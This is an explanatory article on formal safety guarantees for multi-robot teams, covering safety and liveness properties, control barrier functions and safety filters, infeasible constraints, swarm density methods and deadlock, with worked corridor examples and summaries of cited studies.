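# Safe coordination of robot teams: what can be formally guaranteed, and what it suggests for teams of AI agents

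## What a guarantee for a team of robots says

A multi-robot system is a group of robots that share a space, a task or both. Such teams carry goods through warehouses, search disaster sites and deliver packages. The robots are often heavy and move close to people and to one another, so engineers want to know in advance that the robots will never do certain things, above all collide, and that they will do others, such as deliver the goods. Formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, can sometimes provide a guarantee, which is a proved statement that the team has a stated property whenever stated assumptions hold. A guarantee covers every situation that meets the assumptions, including those nobody thought to try, whereas a test shows only what happened when it was run.

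A small example shows what goes into such a guarantee. A corridor between two rows of warehouse shelves is wide enough for only one robot, but it has a bay halfway along where one robot can pull in while another passes. Robot A enters from the west, heading for a packing station beyond the east end. Robot B enters from the east, heading for a shelf beyond the west end, and the two meet head-on.

The *state* of this system is everything about the present that affects what can happen next, here the position and speed of each robot. An *action*, which control engineers call an input, is anything a robot can set for itself, such as its acceleration. A *controller*, or policy, is the rule that determines a robot's action from the information it has. A *model* describes how the state changes. In their survey of the field, *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues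 (2023) write the model of robot *i* as a function F(xᵢ, uᵢ, dᵢ, νᵢⱼ(xⱼ)), where the change in the robot's state depends on its present state x, its input u, disturbances d such as a slippery floor, and a term ν for the influence of the other robots. A *specification* is a precise statement of what the robots must do, should preferably do and must not do.

Now suppose both robots have a top speed of 2 meters per second and brakes that slow them by 1 meter per second every second. From top speed, each needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 meters to stop. If both start braking by the time the gap between them shrinks to 4.5 meters, they stop at least half a meter apart. This is a modest guarantee, and it holds for every speed up to the limit. However, it doesn't prevent the robots from stopping face to face and staying there until someone moves them.

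### Safety and liveness

The half-meter rule is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. The requirement that A eventually reach the packing station is a liveness property, which means that something good must happen at some point. Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) brought these terms into the study of programs that run several processes at once, and roboticists adopted them.

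In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction between safety and liveness precise. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs it permits. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy it, so the violation happens at an identifiable moment. A property is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has some continuation that satisfies it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the robots stay apart and both arrive" combines the safety property that the robots stay apart with the liveness property that both arrive.

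Some requirements are classified unexpectedly under these definitions. "A arrives eventually" is a liveness property, but "A arrives within sixty seconds" is a safety property, because once sixty seconds have passed without A arriving, nothing can undo the violation. Alpern and Schneider also count freedom from deadlock as a safety property. In a deadlock, the robots have stopped short of their goals and will stay stopped unless something intervenes. Freedom from deadlock does not guarantee that the goods are delivered, because A and B could back away from each other and advance again, in step, forever. In practice, a finite recording can show that a safety property was violated but not that a pure liveness property was, however long A has been waiting.

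Safety and liveness also need different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no step can break. A liveness proof uses a quantity that cannot decrease forever, and shows that it keeps decreasing until the good thing happens. The number of floor squares between A and its goal doesn't work as this quantity, because it increases when A has to reverse into the bay, so the proof needs some measure of the pair's progress.

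Safety alone is easy to guarantee, since robots that never move never collide. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2018) describes a trade-off between making a system safe and keeping it usable, because too many restrictions can leave it unusable. Garg and colleagues list combining provable safety with high performance, or with guaranteed resolution of deadlocks, as an open problem, especially where robots see only part of the situation.

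### Properties of one robot and of the team

A speed limit or a ban on entering the zone where people pack boxes applies to each robot separately, so an engineer can check it from that robot's state alone. Garg and colleagues call such properties local. They call the distance between robots a global property, because no single robot's position determines it. They define the safe set for collision avoidance as all the joint states in which ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ > r for every pair of robots, where p is a position and r the required distance. The team is safe if every run that starts in this set stays in it. An engineer can verify that robots avoid the shelves by checking each robot separately, but must consider pairs or small groups to verify that they avoid each other.

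Staying in radio contact is a subtler team property. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes the usual approach, which treats each robot as a node in a graph and draws an edge between any two robots that can sense or reach each other. The team stays in contact as long as this graph is in one piece. That is true exactly when the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the list of links, is positive. For A and B alone, the condition is a maximum distance between them. With a third robot, C, A may move out of C's range as long as B stays in range of both and relays messages. If the links are fixed in advance, a maximum distance for each linked pair is still enough. If the links can change, Garg and colleagues point out that the robots have to compute the eigenvalue jointly, because none of them can compute it from its own position.

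### Centralized and decentralized control

Under centralized control, one computer collects sensor data from all the robots and chooses their actions. In the warehouse, a server that tracks both robots would send B into the bay and let A pass. Under decentralized control, each robot chooses its own actions based on what it senses. A's scanner would detect something in the corridor ahead, and A's controller would have to respond.

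Whether the robots may also exchange messages is a separate question, and the terms for it are used inconsistently. Garg and colleagues use "decentralized" for robots that do not communicate and "distributed" for robots that do, but acknowledge that there is "currently no consensus in the literature". They cite one paper whose decentralized robots communicate with their neighbors, and another that applies the label "fully decentralized" to agents communicating over a changing network. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) distinguishes only between a single controller that decides for everyone and agents that each decide using local information. This broader usage is fine as long as authors state each time whether the robots exchange messages, because messages change what one can prove. If A can announce by radio that it is taking the bay, and B can acknowledge, they can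 agree on an order. Without radio, both have to follow a rule that works even when their scanners give them different pictures of the same corridor.

Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs note in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) that a central planner with full knowledge can coordinate a team precisely, but it needs a very large amount of computation and communication. Decentralized schemes can work with limited information, but guarantees become much harder to preserve.

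### Property, model, assumptions

Every guarantee consists of a property, a model and a set of assumptions. In the corridor guarantee, the property is that the gap never falls below half a meter, and the model is the braking equation. The assumptions are that the gap starts at 4.5 meters or more, that both robots brake on time, and that nothing else is in the corridor. The division between model and assumptions is partly a matter of convention, since the braking rate could be listed under either. A fault in any of the three parts can make the guarantee worthless even if the proof is correct.

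The property itself may be badly stated. Suppose the half meter is the gap between the two chassis, and each robot carries a crate that sticks out 30 centimeters in front. Two robots facing each other can then satisfy the specification while their crates collide. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, warn that when a check reports a violation, the fault may lie in the formalized requirement or the model rather than the robot. But when the system satisfies a badly stated requirement, the check reports no violation that would lead anyone to look for the mistake.

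The model fails if, for example, the floor is wet and the brakes work half as well. Each robot then needs 4 meters to stop, so the two need 8 meters between them, but they have only 4.5. Luckcuck and colleagues call the general problem the "reality gap", meaning that models are never close enough to the world to ensure that results carry over. In the work they surveyed, some researchers left the surroundings out altogether, and others assumed surroundings that were static and known before the robot arrived. Crude models may do better than this suggests. In one study they report, a simple simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs that had turned up in a robot's field tests. But reproducing a known bug is easier than finding an unknown one, and the study tested simulation; Luckcuck and colleagues say only that "perhaps" the same is true of formal models. Another response is to keep checking the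 model while the robot drives. One group they describe proved a ground robot free of collisions, then used the same model to generate monitors that compare the model with the real world during operation.

A failed assumption is harder to notice. If both robots start to brake a tenth of a second late, each travels another 20 centimeters, and they stop 10 centimeters apart. If B is actually a forklift with a human driver, it may not brake at all. Tumova and colleagues describe a type of specification that makes the dependence on assumptions explicit. It has the form "φₑ implies φ_g", where φₑ collects the assumptions about the robot and its surroundings and φ_g is the goal. An implication with a false premise is true, so once an assumption fails, the robots satisfy the specification whatever they do.

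Choosing how much to assume is hard. Tumova and colleagues use the example of an underwater vehicle in ocean currents. If engineers assume very strong currents, no plan may satisfy the specification, but if they assume currents that are too weak, they may lose the vehicle. Tumova and colleagues therefore computed the largest disturbance under which some plan still works. This limit is easier to use than the assumptions behind most guarantees, because an operator can compare it with the day's conditions before launching.

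Garg and colleagues address the same worry by grading theory and practice separately when they compare methods. A method passes on theory if it yields a safe controller under suitable assumptions, and on practice if those assumptions also tend to hold. Safety filters, which change a proposed action as little as possible to make it meet a safety condition, pass on both. However, somebody must first construct a valid filter, and the grade has exceptions. For example, one family of filters considers robots only in pairs, and its guarantee does not extend to the whole team. Methods that learn a certificate (a mathematical object whose existence proves a property of a controller) pass only on theory. Reinforcement learning, which trains controllers by trial and error, also passes only on theory if it includes explicit safety constraints, and passes on neither if it does not.

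### What makes a team harder than one robot

If a warehouse floor is divided into 1,000 squares and a robot's state is just the square it occupies, one robot has 1,000 possible states. Two robots have a million joint states, and ten have 10³⁰, far too many for a computer to visit one at a time. Garg and colleagues mention a method that splits the joint state space into pieces to limit the number of states. On a grid world, the splitting let the method handle four robots instead of two.

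The number of possible orders of events also grows with each added robot. If two robots each take ten steps, at no fixed relative pace, their steps can interleave in 184,756 ways. With three robots, there are more than five trillion ways. Lamport gave the number of possible orders as the reason nobody can exhaustively test a program with several processes.

Besides its size, a team is hard to verify because each robot is part of the others' surroundings. Lamport's example was two processes that share a buffer, one adding messages and the other removing them. Proving each process correct by itself is not enough, because a step by one may falsify something that was true when the other checked it. Lamport therefore added a second stage to the proof, which shows that no step of either process can make any assertion about the other false. Robots can interfere with each other in the same way. Robot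 A's controller might establish that the next five meters are clear, and then robot B drives into them. A third robot can make this worse, because A can't reverse to avoid B if C has come up behind.

Teams also change while they run. Robots leave to recharge, replacements join, and radio links drop and return as shelves block them. A proof about six robots in a fixed network may not hold for seven, or for the same six after a link drops. Garg and colleagues want guarantees that carry over to different numbers of robots and patterns of connection. They also add a class of disturbance that a lone robot seldom faces: messages that arrive late, garbled or not at all, or that come from a malicious sender. In the worst case, delay alone can keep a team from ever reaching agreement or make its motion unstable.

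### Kinds of evidence

No single method covers all of this. Webster and colleagues used three methods to study a robot that hands an object to a human co-worker: an exhaustive check of a formal model, simulation, and experiments with a physical robot. They found a trade-off between coverage and realism. The formal check covered every state of a simplified world. The simulation had more realistic physics but sampled only some of the states. The experiments used a real robot, but time and the availability of volunteers limited the number of trials. When the results differed, the researchers corrected the models or the requirements until the methods agreed.

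Evidence about robot teams falls on the same scale. Proofs can show that a property holds in every run a model allows, whether they use barrier functions to keep the state away from danger or temporal logic to derive a plan from its specification. Exhaustive computer checks can show the same for a model with finitely many states, and they produce a counterexample when the property fails. Sampled tests can expose faults and help estimate how common they are among cases like those sampled. Physical trials can show whether the model was close enough to real brakes, sensors and floors in the few situations that people staged. Operating records can show how often things went wrong under the conditions a deployed fleet met, including some that nobody had thought to model.

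## Proofs that robots stay apart: control barrier functions

The half-meter rule for the corridor covers only the case where two robots meet head-on and both brake. A control barrier function extends the idea to any motion. It is a function h of the state that is at least zero exactly when the state is safe, and engineers use it to limit how fast the robots may approach unsafe states. The limit tightens as h approaches zero, so robots can move freely while they are far apart but have to slow down as they get closer.

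### The barrier condition

Suppose robots A and B must keep their centers at least D = 1 meter apart. Let d be the distance between their centers, and define h = d² − D². The safe set contains exactly the states with h ≥ 0, where the robots are far enough apart. A safety proof must show that this set is forward invariant, meaning a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

The mathematician Mitio Nagumo found the basic condition in 1942, in a German paper that Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. If h is smooth and its gradient is not zero on the boundary, the safe set is forward invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any boundary state. That doesn't tell a designer what the robots should do before they reach the boundary. As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) recount in *Control Barrier Functions*, some later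 methods required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the safe set. This is safe but much too strict, since two robots 5 meters apart could then never come closer than 5 meters. The condition now in use permits an approach that slows down:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where the *gain* γ is a positive number.

For this choice of α, the derivative of e^(γt)h is e^(γt)(dh/dt + γh), which the condition makes at least zero. So e^(γt)h never falls below its starting value h(0), and therefore h(t) ≥ e^(−γt)h(0) ≥ 0. This means h can shrink toward zero but can't cross it. The argument is a case of the comparison lemma, a standard tool for differential inequalities, which *Safety of layered control systems via control barrier morphisms* (2026) recovers from a more abstract version. For other choices of α, suppose h did become negative.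 Since the last moment it was zero, h has been negative, so α(h) has been negative too, and the condition has forced h to rise. But a quantity that starts at zero and rises can't be negative.

The condition also applies outside the safe set, which helps when noise or a bump pushes the robots too close together. If A and B end up 0.8 meters apart, h is −0.36, and with γ = 1 the gap must grow by at least 0.225 meters per second. Ames and colleagues also prove a converse, that if the safe set is closed and bounded and some controller can keep the system inside it, then h satisfies the barrier condition there for some α. So in principle a designer loses nothing by requiring the condition, although finding a suitable h can be difficult.

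In the corridor, dh/dt equals 2d times the rate at which d changes. With γ = 1, the condition limits the closing speed to (d² − 1)/(2d), so each robot can move toward the other at up to half that speed.

| Distance between A and B | Highest closing speed | Each robot's half |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.33 m/s | 0.67 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.42 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 |

If the robots start 3 meters apart and always approach each other as fast as the limit allows, they are 1.99 meters apart after one second, 1.44 after two and 1.03 after five, and the distance never reaches 1 meter.

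### The safety filter

A robot usually has a *nominal* controller already, which steers it toward its goal and may take no account of other robots. A safety filter sits between that controller and the motors. In most robot models, the rate of change of the state is one term that doesn't depend on the command u plus another that is proportional to it. The barrier condition is then a linear inequality in u, which divides the possible commands into an allowed half and a forbidden half. The filter chooses the allowed command closest to the nominal one:

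minimize ‖u − u_nominal‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

This is a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, which computers can solve quickly. If the nominal command satisfies the constraint, it passes through unchanged. When A and B are 3 meters apart, a command of 0.5 meters per second passes, but the filter reduces a command of 1.5 meters per second to 0.67. In an open hall, it would reduce only the part of A's velocity that points toward B and leave sideways motion unchanged. The proof depends only on the filter, so the nominal controller doesn't need to be verified.

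The proof assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a real computer picks a command and holds it until the next update. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) treats this as one of several practical obstacles, along with disturbances, noisy measurements and actuator limits. In the corridor, if both robots hold the highest permitted speed for T seconds, the gap stays at least 1 meter as long as γT ≤ 1. With a gain of 1, the computer can take up to a second per update, but with a gain of 10 it can take only a tenth of a second.

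To allow for disturbances, Garg, Usevitch and colleagues tighten the condition by the fastest change in h that a disturbance of a stated maximum size could cause. For example, if wheel slip can add 0.1 meters per second to the closing speed, the filter lowers the permitted closing speed by the same amount. They also point out that the filter finds the best command only for the present instant, which may lead the robot somewhere it would have been better to avoid.

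### Braking distance and the split between two robots

In the corridor calculation, the robots can change speed instantly. Their real brakes slow them by at most 1 meter per second squared, which would make a gain of 2 dangerous. Both robots could then drive at their top speed of 2 meters per second until they were 4.24 meters apart. From there, the condition would require them to slow down at about 2.1 meters per second squared, twice what their brakes can manage. Each needs 2 meters to stop, so their centers would end up 24 centimeters apart. A control barrier function must leave the robots, at every safe state, some command within their limits that meets the condition, so d² − D² with a gain of 2 doesn't qualify for these robots.

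Acceleration commands pose a further difficulty. Acceleration changes the distance only through the speed, so it doesn't appear in dh/dt. One remedy is a *higher-order* barrier function. The designer defines ψ = dh/dt + λ₁h, where λ₁ is a positive constant, and imposes the barrier condition on ψ instead of h. If ψ and h both start at or above zero, applying the invariance proof twice shows first that ψ stays at or above zero and then that h does.

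Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, built the brakes into the function itself. Let aᵢ and aⱼ be the highest accelerations of robots i and j, and c the speed at which they are closing. If both brake fully, their closing speed falls to zero over a distance of c²/(2(aᵢ + aⱼ)), so they need d − c²/(2(aᵢ + aⱼ)) ≥ D. Solving for the closing speed gives

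hᵢⱼ = √(2(aᵢ + aⱼ)(d − D)) − c

The square root is the highest closing speed from which the pair can still stop approaching before the gap falls to D. At full speed in the corridor, A and B have to start braking when they are 5 meters apart. At 3 meters, the function allows each robot 1.41 meters per second, more than twice the 0.67 in the table, even though it accounts for braking limits and the simpler function does not. Wang and colleagues used α(h) = γh³, and the resulting condition is linear in the two robots' accelerations. A central computer can collect these conditions for every pair and solve one quadratic program for the whole team.

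Splitting each pair's constraint in proportion to the robots' acceleration limits decentralizes the program. Robot i takes the fraction aᵢ/(aᵢ + aⱼ) of the right-hand side and robot j takes the rest. If each robot satisfies its own part, adding the two inequalities gives back the original one, so the invariance proof still holds. Each robot has to measure the other's relative position and velocity, know the other's acceleration limit, and rely on the other to satisfy its part. It doesn't have to know what the other is about to do. Splitting is still common. *GJK-CBF* (2026), which treats robots as solid convex bodies instead of points or disks, splits the constraint and lets the user set the shares for each pair.

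The split makes the robots more cautious than they need to be. Suppose B is standing still 3 meters from A in the simple corridor model. Together they may close at 1.33 meters per second, so A could safely drive at 1.2. But A's half is only 0.67, and its filter slows it to that speed even though B isn't using the other half. Wang and colleagues found the same effect in simulation. Twenty robots on a circle each drove to the opposite side, so they all met in the middle. All of them got through without a collision under both schemes, but the decentralized filters intervened earlier, and the robots were much slower near one another and took longer to finish. The published snapshots end at step 1,000 for the centralized run and step 5,000 for the decentralized one. Unequal controller gains among the robots in the decentralized run may explain some of that difference.

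### Which neighbors matter

A team of 100 robots has 4,950 pairs, and most of them are too far apart to matter. Wang and colleagues proved that robot i can ignore every robot farther away than

R = D + (∛(2(aᵢ + a_max)/γ) + vᵢ + v_max)² / (2(aᵢ + a_min))

where vᵢ is its top speed, v_max is the highest top speed in the team, and a_max and a_min are the highest and lowest acceleration limits.

The proof considers the worst case, in which robot i and a robot beyond R are moving toward each other at top speed and accelerating as hard as they can. Because the distance between them is greater than R, the square root in h exceeds their closing speed by more than the cube root in the formula, so γh³ is greater than 2(aᵢ + a_max). In the same worst case, the derivative of h shows that h can't fall faster than 2(aᵢ + a_max). So dh/dt ≥ −γh³ holds whatever either robot does, and the filter doesn't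 have to enforce it.

With the corridor robots and γ = 1, R is 8.8 meters. A gain of 10 reduces it to 6.6 meters, and no gain can reduce it below 5 meters, the distance at which two robots at full speed must start braking. A designer can therefore choose a gain that brings R within the range of the robots' sensors. The published proof has a small gap. Wang and colleagues limit speed separately along each axis, so a robot driving diagonally can be up to 41 percent faster than the formula assumes. A designer should add a margin for this.

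The theorem keeps each robot's program small however large the team becomes. Its two unknowns are the components of the robot's own acceleration, and its number of constraints depends on how many robots fit within R. Wang and colleagues timed both schemes on a laptop, leaving out distant pairs in each. With 20 robots, one update took 11.8 milliseconds centralized and 6.00 decentralized. With 100 robots, the centralized program took 238.3 milliseconds, and each robot's own program took 8.05. A robot moving at 2 meters per second travels 48 centimeters in the longer time and less than 2 centimeters in the shorter. In the simple corridor model, where γT must not exceed 1, the slower update would limit the gain to about 4, while the faster one would allow more than 120.

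### When no command satisfies every constraint

Everything so far assumes that the quadratic program has a solution. If robots could stop instantly, it would always have one, because standing still satisfies every constraint as long as no two robots are already too close. Robots that need time to brake can get into states where no available command satisfies every constraint.

Suppose A is driving east along the corridor at 1 meter per second. B is 2.2 meters ahead and coming toward it at 1 meter per second, and C is 1.3 meters behind and following at 2 meters per second. All three pairs satisfy hᵢⱼ ≥ 0. With γ = 1, A's share of the constraint with B requires it to brake at 0.91 meters per second squared or more, while its share of the constraint with C requires it to speed up at 0.91 meters per second squared or more. No acceleration satisfies both constraints, however powerful A's motors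 are.

A central computer could resolve this conflict if B and C could brake much harder, but their brakes are too weak. B and C are 3.5 meters apart and closing at 3 meters per second. Even with full braking, the gap shrinks by 2.25 meters to 1.25 meters, and A needs a gap of 2 meters to stay 1 meter from each. So even when each pair of robots, considered alone, can stay a safe distance apart, the whole team may be unable to.

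Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance*, distinguish these two causes: constraints that contradict one another, and constraints that are consistent but require more than the motors can deliver. They detect the first cause with Farkas' lemma, a classical result on linear inequalities. Constraints contradict one another exactly when some weighted sum of them, with no negative weights, cancels all the commands and leaves a false inequality. For A, the two constraints add up to 0 ≤ −1.82. Zhong and colleagues show that the opportunities for such cancellation grow with the square of the team's size. A team of 150 drones has 11,175 pairwise constraints but only 450 command values. Since this doesn't show how often conflicts occur, they also ran simulations.

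In one of their scenarios, all the drones flew toward the same point. With constraints split evenly, each drone's program had no solution at an average of 121 steps per flight in a group of 50 and 242 in a group of 150. The share of drones that reached their destinations without a collision fell from 95.9 percent in the smaller group to 91.6 percent in the larger one. Zhong and colleagues then added a constraint that steers each drone so that its neighbors all lie in roughly the same direction, because a drone can then move away from all of them at once. In the group of 150, this reduced the unsolvable steps to 194 and raised the success rate to 95.9 percent. The added constraint is soft, meaning the program can violate it for a penalty, so it makes conflicts rarer but doesn't rule them out. Every method they tested needed only about 1 or 2 milliseconds of computing time per step, so computing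 time was not the obstacle.

### Braking as a fallback

Braking, the obvious response when the program has no solution, is not always safe with Wang and colleagues' original function. If A, B and C all brake fully, A stops after half a meter. C needs 2 meters to stop but reaches A's stopping point after 1.8, so it hits A. The function only ensures that two robots can stop approaching each other, and for C and A that depended on A continuing to move forward.

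Wang and colleagues therefore designed a more cautious function based on complete stops. A robot with speed v and acceleration limit a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. The function requires two circles, each with one robot's stopping path as its diameter, to be at least D apart. While both robots brake, each stays inside its own circle, so they can't come closer than D. For C following A at the speeds in the example, the smallest permitted gap rises from 1.25 meters to 3 meters. For two robots meeting head-on at full speed, it remains 5 meters.

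The controller has the robot follow the program's solution whenever one exists. Otherwise, the robot brakes as hard as it can and stays where it is until a solution reappears. Wang and colleagues state as a theorem that a robot that starts safe remains safe under this controller. Their supporting lemma covers two robots that start braking at the same moment. The theorem also has to cover a robot that brakes while its neighbor keeps following its own program, but the published proof doesn't work through that case.

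They measured the effect of this caution in a simulation of two robots passing each other. The standard filter overrode the nominal commands for 4.5 seconds, and the filter based on stopping paths overrode them for 5.4. A relaxed version, which can raise the gain for a particular neighbor in exchange for a penalty in the objective, overrode them for only 2.9 seconds. The invariance proof still holds for the relaxed filter, but a solution is not guaranteed to exist. The filter based on stopping paths has a fallback, though a robot that has stopped for safety may end up in a deadlock.

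Other designs stop the robot without a function designed for that purpose. In *Density-Driven Area Coverage for Nonholonomic Multi-Robot Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2026), a robot sets its speed to zero whenever its optimization problem has no solution. According to the paper, this does not by itself satisfy the barrier condition and is "only a safe degradation mechanism".

### Robots of unequal ability

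An even split of the constraint suits identical robots, but a small robot that can move in any direction and a vehicle that can only drive forward are not equally able to get out of the way. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) gives three ways to divide a constraint according to the robots' acceleration limits, all of which preserve the safety proof. Two of them require each robot to know its neighbors' limits. The third is for robots that have to estimate those limits from their own measurements.

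Acceleration limits don't fully describe how a robot can avoid a collision, because a car with strong brakes still can't move sideways. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers five types of robot, from ones that move in any direction to ones that steer like a car and can't reverse. Its barrier function is the squared distance between two robots minus the squared safety distance, in the higher-order form. At each step, the method calculates how strongly each robot can accelerate away from the other. It doesn't assign either robot more of the avoidance than it can carry out, as long as the other can take more.

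They simulated 30 robots in 50 random trials. With even shares, the robots' programs had no solution 3.48 percent of the time, and the new split reduced this to 1.92 percent. Most of the improvement came from the robots that could only drive forward, whose rate fell from 13.47 to 6.62 percent. When a program had no solution, the robot braked as hard as it could. Their safety theorem assumes that every program always has a solution, so its assumption fails even at the lower rate. Robots came closer than the required distance about five times per trial, by 1.8 centimeters on average. That distance includes a margin around each robot's body, so these violations were not necessarily collisions.

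A designer can avoid relying on shares by having each robot treat its neighbors as obstacles that might move in the worst possible way. Kim and colleagues tested two versions of such a filter. In teams of 30, only about 1 percent of the robots reached their goals, and most of the others froze. Under the new split, 89.6 percent reached their goals.

*A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) applies a braking fallback to robots with different capabilities. Each type of robot must have a backup maneuver that is certain to stop it within a known time. The guarantee applies only at the moments when the controller updates its commands, and it doesn't cover whether any robot makes progress.

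### Swarms treated as a density

With thousands of robots, even a list of nearby pairs becomes hard to reason about, and an operator may care more about crowding than about individual robots. *Mean-field* methods replace the list of positions with a density ρ(x), the share of the swarm per unit of area at x. If a robot at x is given velocity u(x), the density changes according to ∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρu) = 0, which means that robots move but don't appear or vanish.

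*Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions* (2024), by Samy Wu Fung and Levon Nurbekyan, extends the barrier condition to densities. The barrier function is now a number H computed from the whole density, for example a small tolerance ε minus the share of the swarm inside an obstacle. Since H is still a single quantity that changes over time, the earlier proof by contradiction also shows that dH/dt ≥ −α(H) keeps H at or above zero. The filter now selects the velocity field closest to the nominal one that satisfies this inequality.

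A rule such as "the density must not exceed a limit anywhere" is awkward to express as a single number. The natural choice, the smallest amount of room left at any place, has no derivative when the most crowded place switches from one spot to another. In *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control*, Gao, Pascual and colleagues (2026) allow H to be a function of place instead. (A Banach space is a type of vector space whose elements can be functions.) For a density limit ρ_max, they take H = ρ_max − ρ and apply the barrier condition at every place at once. In effect, the condition limits the net flow of robots into a place according to the room left there. In a one-dimensional test, they moved a swarm through a stretch with a density limit of 0.2. The filter slowed the swarm and spread it out before the stretch, then let it gather again afterward.

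In their invariance proof, Gao and colleagues assume that the filter's optimization problem always has a solution. Real robots also don't know the exact density, so each robot estimates it from neighbors within communication range. Gao and colleagues prove that the resulting commands approach the ideal ones as the number of robots grows without limit, but they don't bound the error for a swarm of a given size.

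These methods initially covered only robots whose velocity the controller sets directly. *Higher-Order Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions* (Nurbekyan and Wu Fung, 2026) extended them to robots whose acceleration the controller sets, by taking repeated derivatives as in the higher-order method for individual robots. Nurbekyan and Wu Fung simulated 100 robots heading for a target behind a round obstacle. The swarm drove through the obstacle without the filter, but stayed clear of it at every recorded time with the filter. The simulation did not limit acceleration, and they left for later work the question of whether a solution always exists.

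A limit on density makes it likely that two randomly chosen robots are far enough apart, but it does not ensure this for every pair. Gao and colleagues show that if the density never exceeds ε divided by the area of a circle with radius d, two robots drawn at random are at least d apart with probability 1 − ε or more. This is a weak guarantee for a large swarm. With 1,000 robots, a distance of 1 meter and ε = 0.001, there are 499,500 pairs, so the guarantee allows about 500 of them to be too close at any moment. Reducing the expected number to one would require an ε of about 0.000002, and the density limit would then spread the robots over at least 1.5 square kilometers.

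The crowding measure that Nurbekyan and Wu Fung use has the same weakness. It averages a closeness score over all pairs, and their simulation limited that average to 0.35. Two of the 100 robots in the same place would add only 0.0002 to it. Nurbekyan and Wu Fung note that their results do not establish a minimum separation for every pair. If the robots must not touch, each one therefore also needs a pairwise filter.

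## Why safe robots can stop for good, and proofs that they will not

In the corridor example, the barrier condition keeps A and B from colliding. But A still has to go east and B west, so they end up almost motionless a meter apart, in a deadlock that waiting will not end.

### How a safety filter comes to return zero

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, trace the problem to the structure of the safety filter. The filter treats safety as a hard constraint, but reaching the goal enters only through a cost function whose value the filter does not limit. If zero is the allowed velocity closest to the nominal one, the filter correctly returns zero. Grover and colleagues therefore call a robot deadlocked when its filtered command is zero but its nominal command is not.

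They then examine the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard equations that a solution to such an optimization problem must satisfy. For a deadlocked robot i with position pᵢ, goal gᵢ and controller gain kᵢ, these give

kᵢ(gᵢ − pᵢ) = ½ Σⱼ μᵢⱼ(pⱼ − pᵢ)

The left side is the nominal velocity, which acts like a force pulling the robot toward its goal. Each multiplier μᵢⱼ ≥ 0 on the right acts like the stiffness of a spring pushing robot i away from robot j, and it is zero unless the two are at the safety distance. In a deadlock, the pushes cancel the pull. Robots therefore deadlock only at the edge of the safe set, and a robot with one neighbor at the safety distance is stuck only if its goal lies straight behind that neighbor. With two such neighbors, it is stuck if its goal lies anywhere in the wedge between them. In *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems*, Grover,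 Liu and Sycara (2019) had already found the same balance of forces for robots that control their acceleration, using Wang and colleagues' braking-based barrier function.

### The head-on theorem, and how often robots get stuck

Suppose two robots and their goals all lie on one line, and each robot's goal is beyond the other robot. Grover and colleagues prove that the two will deadlock whatever their controller gains. At first both robots are far enough apart to follow their nominal commands. Then one robot's constraint takes effect, and later the other's. From that moment, the distance between them is

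d(t) = √((d₀² − D²)e^(−γt) + D²)

where d₀ is the distance when the second constraint takes effect. With d₀ = 3 and D = γ = 1, this formula gives the distances calculated earlier for the corridor. Both the nominal velocity and the filter's correction always point along the line, so neither robot ever moves sideways. Making one robot more aggressive changes when each phase begins but not how the last one ends.

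In open space, this deadlock breaks easily. If the line between the robots tilts slightly, part of each robot's nominal velocity points sideways, the filter lets that part through, and the robots slide around each other. Grover and colleagues show that the deadlock states of two robots have measure zero, so a state picked at random is almost certainly not one of them. In their experiments with two small wheeled robots, sensor noise made the necessary alignment so hard to achieve that they had to start the robots in a deadlock to test their remedy, but three robots did deadlock on their own. Exact alignment isn't necessary in a narrow corridor either, because the walls keep the robots from sliding around each other.

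The simulation study *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* gives some idea of how often this happens. It ran each type of filter through the same 100 trials, in which five robots drove between random places in a circular enclosure. With a central filter, all the robots arrived in every trial. Decentralized filters that split each constraint evenly gridlocked in 4 trials, and those that made each robot fully responsible for avoiding the others gridlocked in 3. Both decentralized kinds also let robots come too close in some trials. Enlarging the safety margin to prevent this raised the gridlocks to 5 and 11, respectively. A central filter would still stall two robots that met exactly head-on, since its corrections also point along the line between them, but random starts almost never produce such a meeting.

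One decentralized method in the study matched the central filter. Each robot computes commands for the whole team, then corrects its guesses about the others using their measured accelerations. However, the method's safety proof covers only two robots.

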